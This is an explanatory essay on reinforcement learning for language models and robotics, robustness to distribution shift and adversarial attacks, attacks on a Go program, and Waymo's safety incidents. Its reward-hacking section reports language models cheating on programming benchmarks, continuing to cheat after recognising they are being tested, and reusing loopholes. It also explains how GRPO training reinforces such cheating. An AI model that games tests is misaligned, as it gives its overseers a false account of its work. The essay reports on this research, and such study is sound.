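In 2025 Yue and colleagues compared RL-trained models with their base models. According to the summary in *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), the RL models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had hundreds. Almost all the problems that an RL model could solve could also be solved by its base model.

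Both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves problem X in 30% of attempts and problem Y in 2%, and after RL it solves X in 90% and never solves Y. Its average success on a single attempt has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL model solves only X. Researchers call this effect sharpening. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a mild case in a Qwen model, where RL raised the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) by 2.1 points but lowered the success rate within 64 attempts (pass@64) from 66.7% to 63.3%.

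The training procedure helps explain the loss. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success. In nearly every group all the advantages are zero, so the model gets little feedback on the problems that most need new reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the obstacle and argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can overcome it.

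Some results show RL models surpassing their base models. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) contrasts Yue's finding with ProRL, in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model with RL for an unusually long time. They reported that it solved problems the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in a single model. After RL on mathematics, their Qwen model solved fewer AIME 2024 problems within 1,024 attempts than before. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

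Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies the models used. RL reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one coding question, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the RL model mostly used binary search. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model could never use binary search there. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes the middle position that RL adds a few decisions the base model would not make.

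Yang's own study suggests that RL rarely lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, at least in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It compares 20 published RL models with their starting models on physics and mathematics, with eight attempts per problem, and divides each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong all eight times. The third part never exceeded 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and just 3.5% of these wins held up. However, all 20 starting models could already reason at length, so the study doesn't show what RL adds to a model that has never learned to do so.

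When the token limit was tight, RL raised scores mostly by helping models finish their answers within it. On the problems where RL had helped most, the starting models with a limit of 64,000 tokens scored higher than the RL models had with 4,000. In those cases RL had made answers shorter, and a user could have matched its gains by allowing longer answers instead.

Even pure sharpening can be valuable, because a user with one attempt and no program to pick out the right answer among hundreds benefits only from a higher pass@1. On long tasks, the distinction between new and old abilities also becomes less clear. Suppose a task takes 40 steps. A base model that chooses correctly at each step half the time would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. If RL raises the chance per step to 95%, the model succeeds about once in eight. The base model could already make every correct choice, but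 it would not have completed the task in any practical number of attempts. Epoch AI likewise credits RL with enabling models to do many of METR's tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of reasoning.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes RL as one of several techniques for drawing out abilities created by pretraining. If that is right, better pretraining should also raise what RL can achieve. Khatri and colleagues found this when they applied ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger pretrained model. It overtook their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute and was on track to level off at a much higher performance. A developer whose RL run has levelled off can therefore start again from a stronger pretrained model.

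## Why is reinforcement learning called unreliable?

Deep RL has had a reputation for being unreliable since the 2010s. The same program could produce a skilled agent in one run and a useless one in the next, and some agents earned high rewards without doing what their designers wanted. That reputation is partly outdated. For example, Khatri and colleagues could forecast the second half of a large RL run from the first half. But researchers still report runs that collapse and results they cannot repeat, including when training language models.

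### What makes training unstable

An RL agent collects its own data by acting, so a poor policy also produces poor data, unlike in supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes a run in which HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for moving forward quickly, learned to travel on its back. Irpan guesses that it first fell forward by chance, which earned more than standing still, and then found that a hard push produced a backflip and slightly more reward. Once it flipped every time, nearly all its data came from flips. Learning to slide along upside down was then a smaller change than learning to stand up and run.

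An agent therefore has to balance trying new actions against repeating those that have worked. It can get stuck repeating what worked early on if it experiments too little, but too much experimenting produces data that teach it little. It also learns only about situations it reaches through its own play, which is one reason people could later beat superhuman Go programs with unusual strategies.

Rewards are also often rare. If an agent must make ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, random actions succeed about once in a million attempts, and until then the agent has nothing to learn from. When a reward does arrive, it may be partly due to luck, and it doesn't show which of the earlier actions mattered. Long tasks make this worse. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) compares two algorithms for training language models to act over many steps. The first learns from the total reward of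 each attempt, so chance successes and failures make its updates erratic. The second, GRPO, compares each attempt with the average of its group, as described in the previous section. GRPO did so much better that a 3-billion-parameter model trained with it beat a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the first algorithm.

Many RL algorithms also train a network to estimate the value of each situation, meaning the total reward still to come. Instead of waiting to see how an attempt ends, they adjust the estimate towards

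r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the network's own estimate for the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This is temporal-difference (TD) learning. It is efficient, but an error in one estimate becomes part of the target for another.

In the worst case, the errors grow without limit. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and values one situation at w and the next at 2w. There are no rewards, so w should be 0. If w starts at 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the target for the first situation is 0.99 × 2, or 1.98. Moving w towards that target also raises the estimate for the second situation, which raises the next target. If each update closes a tenth of the gap, w grows by about 10% every time and passes 100 after 50 updates. Training equally often on the second situation would correct the error, but an algorithm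 that learns from old or uneven data may not. Language models trained with GRPO avoid this particular problem because GRPO has no value network (Li, 2026, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*).

### How researchers measured the problem

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran TRPO, a standard algorithm of the time, ten times on the HalfCheetah task, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as though they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

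However, there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and Irpan points out that a result like this takes careful selection. It shows what a researcher could publish by picking runs, more than what an honest comparison would usually find. But Henderson and colleagues did find papers that reported only their best few runs, or averaged fewer than five runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep RL paper it reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

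The implementation and the network size affected scores even more than the seed did. With the same settings, three public implementations of TRPO averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, an algorithm called PPO averaged 2,790 points with two layers of 64 units and 61 with layers of 400 and 300. A researcher could therefore make a new method look good by comparing it with a weak version of TRPO or PPO.

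Irpan's own example was a far easier task, balancing a simulated pendulum. After weeks of fixing bugs, he ran the program ten times with different random seeds, and three runs failed. If supervised learning failed this often, Irpan would be confident that the code had a bug. In RL he could not tell a bug from badly chosen settings or bad luck, which slowed research.

Averaging three to five runs does not solve this. Suppose method A scores 900 in 70% of runs and 0 in the rest, while method B scores 700 every time. B is better on average (700 against 630) and never fails. But if a researcher runs each method five times, A will have the higher average whenever at least four of its runs succeed, which happens 53% of the time. With three runs each, A has the higher average 34% of the time, and even with 100 runs each, this happens about 5% of the time. A's long-run average of 630 also doesn't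 describe any single run, since each run scores either 900 or 0.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested how much published results depended on the number of training runs. They trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small random sets of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Most papers on this benchmark used three or five runs, but the usual summary, the median score across games, needed 50 to 100 to be reliable. At least one published ranking of two algorithms was probably reversed.

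Some of the apparent progress came from differences in how papers scored algorithms. Some papers reported the highest score a run reached at any point in training, while others reported the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm, DER, by its highest score, as had been done for the newer CURL, DER did far better than CURL's published result. Researchers knew that relying on only a few runs was risky, but even five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games could take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

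### What has improved

Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting a range of plausible scores instead of a single number. They also proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median to give a stable estimate, but it can hide failures. In the example above, 100 runs of method A would include about 30 failures, and the interquartile mean would leave out 25 of them and come to 810.

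Algorithms have also become less sensitive to their settings. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues presented DreamerV3, which beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with one fixed configuration. It learns a world model of its environment and uses the model's predictions to improve its policy. An earlier preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), credits techniques such as normalisation, which keeps numbers in a standard range whatever the task. This directly addresses a problem Henderson and colleagues had found, that multiplying all the rewards by a constant could stop an agent from learning. These results do not show how much DreamerV3's performance varies between seeds.

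A world model can also let an agent learn from data it did not collect itself. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) describes a successor, Dreamer 4, that learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft purely from existing recordings. A bad policy early in training could not spoil those recordings, though it could still exploit errors in the world model.

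RL can now also use much deeper networks. Irpan quoted the researcher Andrej Karpathy's comment that very deep networks had "no power here", because the bottleneck was how little feedback RL provided. In 2025 Kevin Wang and colleagues trained networks of up to 1,024 layers on simulated movement tasks, instead of the usual two to five, and performance rose substantially. Their agents received no reward and learned to reach goals from their own experience, which gave them much more feedback than a rare reward would.

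Results still vary between seeds. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO and SAC, another common algorithm, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. On a pendulum task, 30% of PPO runs failed, the same share as in Irpan's test eight years earlier, though the algorithm and the exact task differed. Scores often formed two separate clusters, as in the example of method A.

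They compared algorithms by the gap between a very good run (the 95th percentile) and a very bad one (the 5th), as a share of the possible score. On tasks where every algorithm could make some progress, the gap averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, which uses a learned model of the environment. In their supervised experiments, the gap never exceeded 5%. Normalisation inside the network narrowed the gap for PPO but not for SAC. TD-MPC did consistently badly on 17 of 48 tasks, where even a very good run scored below 200 out of 1,000.

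Repeating a run exactly is easier than getting similar results with different random seeds. In *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, five runs of a hovering drone with the same seed gave matching learning curves, while the curves from five runs with different seeds varied widely. Fixing the seed lets other researchers check a result, but not whether they would get it with another seed.

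### Networks that stop learning

Some agents learn well at first and then gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause can be a common type of unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training pushes the unit's weights so far that its input is negative in every situation, its output stays at zero even when the weights change slightly, so gradient descent can no longer revive it. RL is prone to such problems because the network must keep relearning as changes in the policy shift the data and the value targets.

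Researchers have not settled on a full explanation for loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) calls the precise cause unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) claims to have found two causal mechanisms, but six months later *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) still said that researchers had not clearly identified the causes. In its experiments with PPO, loss of plasticity depended strongly on how much randomness the policy used to explore.

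The usual remedies for plasticity loss include periodically resetting part or all of the network and letting it relearn from stored experience. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tested such methods on three control tasks with added noise. The methods helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations became noisier. But combining resets with a form of normalisation, another remedy, gave worse results than resets alone. In the hardest settings, the main cause of failure was unstable TD learning, which keeping the network plastic does not fix.

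Loss of plasticity may also be milder outside the laboratory. Most experiments switch abruptly from one task to another, but *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds much less loss when the change is gradual, as it may be in many real environments.

### Old problems in language models

RL for language models starts from a pretrained network that can already solve some of the problems, so it receives rewards more often than a robot that starts from nothing. But researchers have repeated some of the old mistakes. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that determines how a trained model picks its tokens. Scores on small mathematics tests had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points.

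Small test sets make scores noisy. The 2024 AIME set has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each one, its score has a standard deviation of about 8 points from chance alone. Several papers had reported gains from applying RL to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but those gains fell within this noise. RL helped more with models that had not already learned to reason from a stronger model's examples. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten test runs on sets this small, which takes far less compute than ten training runs.

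Better testing would remove some of the disagreement between results that people blame on training. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines labels that sort training problems by difficulty. Labels based on two separately trained models disagreed about which problems belonged in a category, but testing a single model twice produced about 81% as much disagreement.

Results also vary between training runs. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), a new method beat GRPO by 8.6% to 7.6% on the main seed when each model had one attempt per problem, but it lost by 0.1 and 0.5 points on two other seeds. With 256 attempts per problem, it won on all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. If the paper had used only the main seed, it would have reported both improvements, although the one with a single attempt was probably due to chance.

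Large models are too expensive to train dozens of times. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model and found that changing the seed mattered more than any change to the data or method. Detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version. Detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40, because halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Li found a bug in widely used training software that could hide the problem altogether. It had stopped the seed from affecting the order of the data, so runs that should have differed came out identical.

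The effect of the random seed varies greatly between studies. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), results from RL on programming problems varied little, with a standard deviation of about half a point or less at 32 billion parameters and up to one point at 7 billion. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), some runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent collapsed early, while one that did not collapse achieved the study's best result for the type of reward used in those runs. The paper presents this split as a hypothesis, based on only six runs.

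One cause of collapse, now well understood, is that the program that writes answers and the one that trains the model assign different probabilities to the same tokens. This mismatch also lowered the performance ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates its effect by making the two programs agree exactly. With ordinary software, a 30-billion-parameter model improved for 280 steps, and then its average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With matched software and everything else the same, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753.

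Large differences in the probabilities of a few tokens can cause most of the instability. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes sequences in which some tokens had a probability above 0.4 in one program and as low as 0.01 in the other, while the probabilities of the remaining tokens differed by about 0.001. Filtering out these sequences prevented the collapse. This kind of instability is a software fault that engineers can fix, not an inherent limit of learning from rewards.

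A result can also be real but hold for only one family of models. Several teams found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the training rewarded wrong answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports this for Qwen3-8B but not for Llama or OLMo models of similar size. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the test problems were in Qwen's pretraining data, and the training helped the model recall them. On new problems that were not in that data, only correct rewards helped. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) disputes this explanation because it finds similar effects without contamination when a model is already good at the task. On either explanation, a researcher who tested only Qwen on mathematics could credit a training method with a gain that came from the model.

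### When training succeeds at the wrong goal

Reward hacking is a separate failure in which training succeeds at increasing the agent's reward, but the reward does not measure what the designers wanted. Irpan retells the best-known example, a boat-racing game that OpenAI used. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race, but it earned points for passing checkpoints and collecting power-ups. Repeatedly collecting power-ups earned more points than finishing, so the agent learned to do that. More seeds or a more stable algorithm would not have fixed the problem.

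Stronger optimisation can make this worse, partly because it finds more tricks. Suppose a language model finds a way to cheat a programming test once in 100,000 attempts. A training run of 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of including a successful cheat, while a run of a million attempts will almost certainly include at least one.

Training then reinforces the cheating. If 40% of a model's honest attempts at a problem succeed and cheating always passes the test, the average reward is about 0.4 while cheating is rare. Under GRPO's basic rule, every success then has an advantage of +0.6 and every failure −0.4. Honest attempts average zero but cheating averages +0.6, so each update tends to make cheating more common. On a harder problem, where only 5% of honest attempts succeed, cheating averages +0.95, so training favors cheating most on the problems that the model rarely solves honestly.

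*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) finds this pattern in finished models. On hard programming tasks, leading models tended to obtain the answer instead of working it out, and some kept cheating after recognising that they were being tested. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models playing a series of text games often took several games to discover a loophole, and were then much more likely to use it again. Two of the five models did not cheat in that setup.

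A low cheating rate on one benchmark is poor evidence that a model won't cheat on another. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But *SpecBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated in 84% of cases on Kernel-Bench, where agents write fast code for GPUs, and GPT-5.1-Codex in about 70%. On another set of programming tasks, ALE-Bench, the average across models was 44%. The gap between the measured score and real performance widened as agents had more steps.

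No remedy in these studies works everywhere. *SpecBench* tests retrospection, in which an agent reviews its own work. On Kernel-Bench, two of the four versions lowered the average rate from 78.5% to about 60%, and the other two did not help. But on ALE-Bench, one version raised the average rate from 44% to 65%.

Developers can also change the reward. Luv Verma's handbook *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When an agent exploited a reward made of several parts, Verma's remedy was to make the reward depend on a correct answer, so that the agent could not earn reward for good form alone. This works only if the check for correctness is hard to exploit. Rewarding only the final result also brings back the problem of rare rewards. Irpan describes a robot that earned reward for how high it lifted the bottom of a toy block, and learned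 to tip the block over instead. Rewarding only a finished stack would have removed the loophole, but this approach often leaves an agent with too few successes to learn from.

### Practice, algorithms and rewards

Too few runs, tiny test sets and selective reporting are faults of research practice that would make any noisy method look unreliable. Researchers could correct them without changing the algorithms, though the cost of large models makes this harder each year.

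Training runs that fail on some random seeds, diverging value estimates and lost plasticity do come from the algorithms. Researchers have made partial progress on these problems since 2018, and the software mismatch shows that some apparent flaws of RL were ordinary engineering errors. Developers can keep much of the remaining unreliability from reaching users by training several times and releasing the best result, but only if they can afford the extra runs and can tell which result is best.

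Reward hacking comes from the choice of reward. It undermines the safeguard of picking the run with the highest reward, because that run may be the one that most exploits the reward's flaws. Better algorithms and more compute do not correct a faulty reward, and they can make its loopholes easier to find. Of the complaints about RL, this one best supports the critics' claim that some failures do not shrink with scale, although better rewards could address it without a new architecture.

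## Do larger networks cope better with unfamiliar or hostile inputs?

Developers who train a network several times usually pick the best version using test examples that resemble the training data. In use, the network will also receive inputs that don't. Some are unfamiliar by accident, like a road sign half covered in snow, and others are hostile, because somebody has searched for an input that makes the network fail. In 2018 Marcus argued that networks do badly outside the region their training examples cover. Later measurements suggest that larger networks cope better with most unfamiliar inputs, but size alone helps much less against an attacker.

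### New photographs of the same things

Even a slight distribution shift can lower accuracy. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs long used to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both, closely following the original procedures. Existing classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs and 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 ones. The results suggested that accuracy fell because the networks could not handle slightly harder photographs, not because researchers had tuned the networks to the old test sets over the years.

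The classifiers that did best on the old photographs also did best on the new ones, and each extra point of accuracy on the old set brought more than one on the new. If it brought 1.2, for example, a classifier that improved from 70% to 80% on the old set might go from 57% to 69% on the new one, so the gap would shrink only from 13 points to 11.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that accuracy on shifted data also tracked ordinary accuracy for satellite images and wildlife photographs. The relationship held across network designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. Better designs and more data therefore improved accuracy on unfamiliar images about as much as the gains in ordinary accuracy would predict. The link was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for one collection of tissue images.

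Models trained on broader data could do better than this trend. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, was trained on about 400 million captioned images from the web instead of one carefully labelled collection. It lost much less accuracy on several shifted versions of ImageNet than earlier classifiers that were equally accurate on the original. This result fits both Marcus's account and his opponents', because broader data enlarge the region the training examples cover.

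Model size also helps. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested image networks on altered pictures, including ones with random noise, overlaid shapes and common image faults. The share of alterations that fooled a network followed

share fooled (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀ N

where N is the number of parameters. Ten times the parameters therefore lowered the share by about 13 percentage points, from nearly 50% for some small networks to under 15% for the largest. The line can't continue forever, since it would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters. And most of these alterations were ready-made, so the result says more about unfamiliar images than about attacks designed for a particular network.

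### Cues that work only in training

Networks often fail on shifted data because of shortcut learning, in which they rely on a cue that happens to work in the training data. Marcus's copying networks are a simple example. They trained only on even numbers, so leaving the last binary digit at 0 always worked.

Shortcuts can survive a large increase in data. Suppose 95% of the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A network that classifies them by the ground alone will be right 95% of the time, both on these photographs and on new ones from the same source, but it will label a cow on a beach a camel. Ten times as many photographs of the same kind leave the shortcut just as useful. They also contain ten times as many exceptions, and a network with enough capacity can lower its loss further by learning the shapes of the animals. The copying experiment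 had no exceptions to learn from, so increasing scale could not help in this way.

Scale likewise helps language models cope with some changes to their inputs but not others. *FLUKE* (2025) altered school mathematics problems in eleven ways and tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on them. The table gives the models' scores for lost robustness, in percent, for five of the changes. Lower is better.

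| Change | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Capital letters | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Conjunctions | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Concepts | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |

Across all eleven changes, the average fell from 10.4 to 3.8 and then rose to 5.4, so moving to the largest model brought no further gain. Negation remained hard at every size. A model can ignore a misspelling if it recognises the type of problem, but a "not" may reverse the problem's meaning.

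A larger model can also be more robust than a smaller one with nearly the same ordinary score. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) split the same text into tokens in unusual ways. On mathematics problems in several languages, models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters both had ordinary scores of about 45%. With random splits, the smaller model lost 21% of its performance and the larger one lost 16%. Across the paper's tests, most of the improvement in robustness came between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

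*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) also found an advantage for scale. It tested 21 language models by giving them a few worked examples in the prompt, some with wrong labels. Models with more capacity generally tolerated more wrong labels, although one with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 7 billion. Some small models seemed robust when judging whether a text was positive or negative, but only because they relied on what they had learned in training and made little use of the examples.

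Most of the language models in these tests are small, and even Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024. The tests show a trend across sizes, but the best models of late 2026 may handle these particular changes far better.

### Inputs designed to cause errors

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, to make a network answer wrongly. For an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss

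L(f(x + δ), y)

as large as possible, where f is the network. On CIFAR-10, the usual rule is that no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack uses the same mathematics as training. Back-propagation calculates how the loss responds to each colour value, and the attack moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It repeats this several times and stays within the limit.

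Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because there are many of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each change shifts the network's score by 0.01 in the harmful direction, the total shift is about 31. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the score by about 0.6. A network can therefore cope well with random noise but fail against an attack that looks no worse to a person.

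The standard defence is adversarial training, which means attacking the training images too and teaching the network to label them correctly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) worked out scaling laws for this method. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula extended to include image quality. Each training step took nine times as much computation as usual because it included a ten-step attack.

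Following their scaling laws, they matched the previous best result with 20% less training compute. With more compute, their best network labelled 74% of attacked images correctly, up from 71%. It scored 94% on unaltered images, while the best ordinary networks score nearly 100%.

However, the formula predicted that accuracy under attack would rise slowly and level off near 90%, roughly the human score, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known training run, even though the task is only to sort thumbnail-sized pictures into ten categories. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that meaningful progress needs more efficient training methods and better architectures, not just scale.

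Part of the 90% limit comes from the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 could not reliably identify 727 of the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. No network could be expected to give the original labels for such images, which included a horse changed so much that people no longer saw a horse. With these images removed, the network scored 79% and people an estimated 96%. Three people from one laboratory are a small sample, but the 17-point gap is large. The forecast of 10³⁰ FLOP is less certain, because it extends a fitted curve far beyond the experiments, and a better training method would change the curve.

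Later work on language models also finds that size alone is an unreliable defence. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked three reward models, which score other models' answers during reinforcement learning. The model with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion, and inserting sentences into the text fooled larger models more often. Such weaknesses also make reward hacking easier. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that more compute predictably improves attacks but larger models are not consistently harder to attack, which gives attackers an advantage.

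Larger networks seem to learn defences better than smaller ones when they train on attacks, but they may not learn any from data that contain no attacks. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) studied search systems that use neural networks to match questions with documents. Their robustness to attack fitted a scaling law poorly after ordinary training but well after adversarial training.

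### Beating a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The opponent won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that was searching deeply enough to be well above human level. KataGo misjudged the safety of stones that formed a ring, and let the opponent capture them. Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in image recognition, because the best programs play far better than any person, an opponent can make only legal moves, and the winner is never in dispute.

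In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions with such rings to the program's training. KataGo stopped losing to the original opponent, but when the researchers trained that opponent further, using 8% as much compute as the defence had, that opponent's win rate rose from zero to 92%. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the final defender's compute, still beat it in 81% of games. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which also lost to the same kind of attack.

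Opponents usually won less often when the program used more computation to examine more positions before each move. But even at about 65,000 positions per move, one opponent won 56% of its games against a version of KataGo from May 2024, which had trained on many examples of the earlier attacks.

The attackers played Go poorly by normal standards, and people can easily learn to defend against their strategies. KataGo will still defeat almost anyone who plays normally. But its average skill is a weak guide to its worst-case performance, because training and ordinary games rarely include the positions an attacker will look for.

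Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself. If both players misjudge rings, neither exploits the error, so a shortcut that works for almost every other shape goes uncorrected. Changing the network design did not fix the fault, which should make critics less confident that a new architecture would remove such faults, although the change was only from one neural network to another, not to a system with explicit rules.

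### Driverless cars

Driverless cars meet many strange situations on the road, even when no one is attacking them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its cars rely on learning but also use laser sensors, detailed maps and remote staff, so their record tests the whole system rather than a single network.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with no one at the wheel. According to Waymo's own analysis, they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries was 95% lower.

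An independent study supports much of this. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The advantage varied by city, and the institute's president warned that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), other critics object that the comparison sets new cars with expensive sensors against all human drivers, including distracted ones in old cars. Some of the advantage may therefore come from automatic braking.

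On 11 November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and that another tried the next day to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state called the cars an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere but continued city rides.

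An earlier software update did not stop Waymo's cars from entering closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety agency, six cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April, and seven drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco on one day in May. The software had failed to recognise the zones or had prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated it and resumed freeway driving in late June. From the start of October, 11 more cars entered closed lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo had restricted where its cars could drive to reduce the risk.

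The crash figures and the ban are compatible. The human benchmark covers city streets but not freeways, which Waymo opened to passengers only in November 2025. The figures also count injuries, and Waymo reports none from the freeway incidents, but a regulator has to act on a danger before it hurts anyone.

An average can also hide a rare but serious fault. Waymo's rate implies about 180 injury crashes up to June 2026, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. If all 13 cars that entered construction zones that spring had injured someone, and all 13 crashes had been included in the count, the reduction would have been 81%. Phil Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that such summary figures can make unusual cases seem less important.

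Human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent, but every car in the fleet runs similar software, so a situation that confuses one is likely to confuse the next, as happened with the seven cars in May. Confusion is also more dangerous at high speed. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* points out that a car in a city can often get out of a confusing situation by braking, while on a freeway it needs far more distance to stop and may not have time to wait for a remote operator.

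Koopman attributes the errors to Waymo's move towards a system that learns from examples instead of following engineers' rules. He thinks a familiar thing in an unusual setting, such as a gap between two cones, can mislead such a system. That would be distribution shift or a shortcut, but this is an outsider's diagnosis. The federal filing describes what the software did wrong but not why.

Two studies of scaling in driving models don't show whether more data and compute would fix this, because both measure average performance, which the freeway incidents would barely affect. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) used about 500,000 hours of driving data and found that its models improved as a power law in compute. They also improved in tests where the model's own driving changed what happened next. In the simulator experiments of *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous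 Driving* (2026), by contrast, a model that imitated recorded driving approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes.

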